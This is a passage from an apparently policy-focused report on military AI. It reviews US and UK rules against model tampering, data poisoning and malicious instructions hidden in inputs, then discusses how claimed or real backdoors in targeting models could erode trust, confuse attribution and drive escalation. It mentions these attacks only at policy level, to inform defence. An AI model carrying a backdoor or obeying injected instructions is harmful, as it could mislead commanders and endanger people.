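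Congress has been more specific about security. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence secretary to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as model tampering and malicious instructions hidden in inputs. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI suppliers that addresses data poisoning and adversarial tampering. The act binds the secretary directly, but suppliers have to comply once the requirements are in procurement rules or their contracts.

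A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This provenance rule is binding, but it covers software development and not the intelligence records that the finished software reads.

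The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The first part is a directive that defence organisations must follow, and such publications normally put guidance in a separate second part. Unlike Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 clearly covers decision-support software, because it applies to defence AI generally. It applies throughout a system's life, including its data, testing, security and use, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Because it is an internal rule, the ministry can change it without Parliament's approval.

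| Text | Binding? | Relevance to corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the US defence department | Testing must consider enemy countermeasures |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Sets internal goals and deadlines | Promotes data sharing more than data checking |
| Defence authorisation act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Yes, by law; on suppliers through contracts | Orders measures against tampering and data poisoning |
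| Software instruction of September 2026 | Yes, within the department | Requires records of models and datasets |
| JSP 936, first part | Yes, within UK defence | Covers data and security throughout a system's life |
| NSA and CISA data-security guidance | No | Recommends signatures and provenance records |

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the non-binding, US-led Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It also urges states to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. None of these texts seems to set a general rule that an operator must see evidence from outside the system before approving its recommendation. A force could therefore test its software, protect its data and train its officers, and still give them only a summary to approve.

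### Trust, attribution and escalation

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office published in September, examines how such attacks could affect relations between states, including credibility, trust, attribution and escalation. It recommends ways to make the attacks less likely and less harmful. It argues that research on military AI and strategic stability has concentrated on systems that work and paid little attention to what happens when an enemy disrupts them. Proposals for international rules rarely address the danger either.

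Trust can suffer even without a successful attack. If an enemy convincingly claims to have poisoned a targeting model, commanders may stop using it, and tests can't prove that it has no backdoor. The enemy then gets much of the benefit of an attack with little effort. Allies who share data may also hesitate to rely on each other's systems. The opposite mistake is to keep trusting a system because admitting doubt would make the country look weak.

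Attribution is difficult because an accident can look like sabotage. Suppose a recogniser suddenly starts missing tanks, and investigators find a pattern that appears in 60% of deliberate attacks and 10% of ordinary faults. If one such failure in 50 is an attack in peacetime, finding the pattern raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 11%. If officials in a crisis believe that one failure in five is an attack, the same pattern raises their estimate from 20% to 60%, and they may blame the enemy for a fault with an ordinary cause, such as snow. A government that has struck the wrong building could also claim that somebody had hacked its software, and outsiders might be unable to disprove it.

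The precautions taken after a false warning can also lead to escalation. The National Security Archive reports that after the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see US forces going on alert and put their own on alert, creating a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could not rule it out.

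AI in conventional forces could make such a crisis harder to manage. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that AI may leave less time for decisions, and that an opaque recommendation can bias a leader towards acting. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability, but does create more room for human error and miscalculation. The 1979 case supports her first point, since test data caused a nuclear alarm decades before modern AI. It also suggests giving leaders direct access to sensors that don't depend on the AI system. Saved sensor readings and provenance records would help investigators, but examining them could take days, and Brzezinski reportedly believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.
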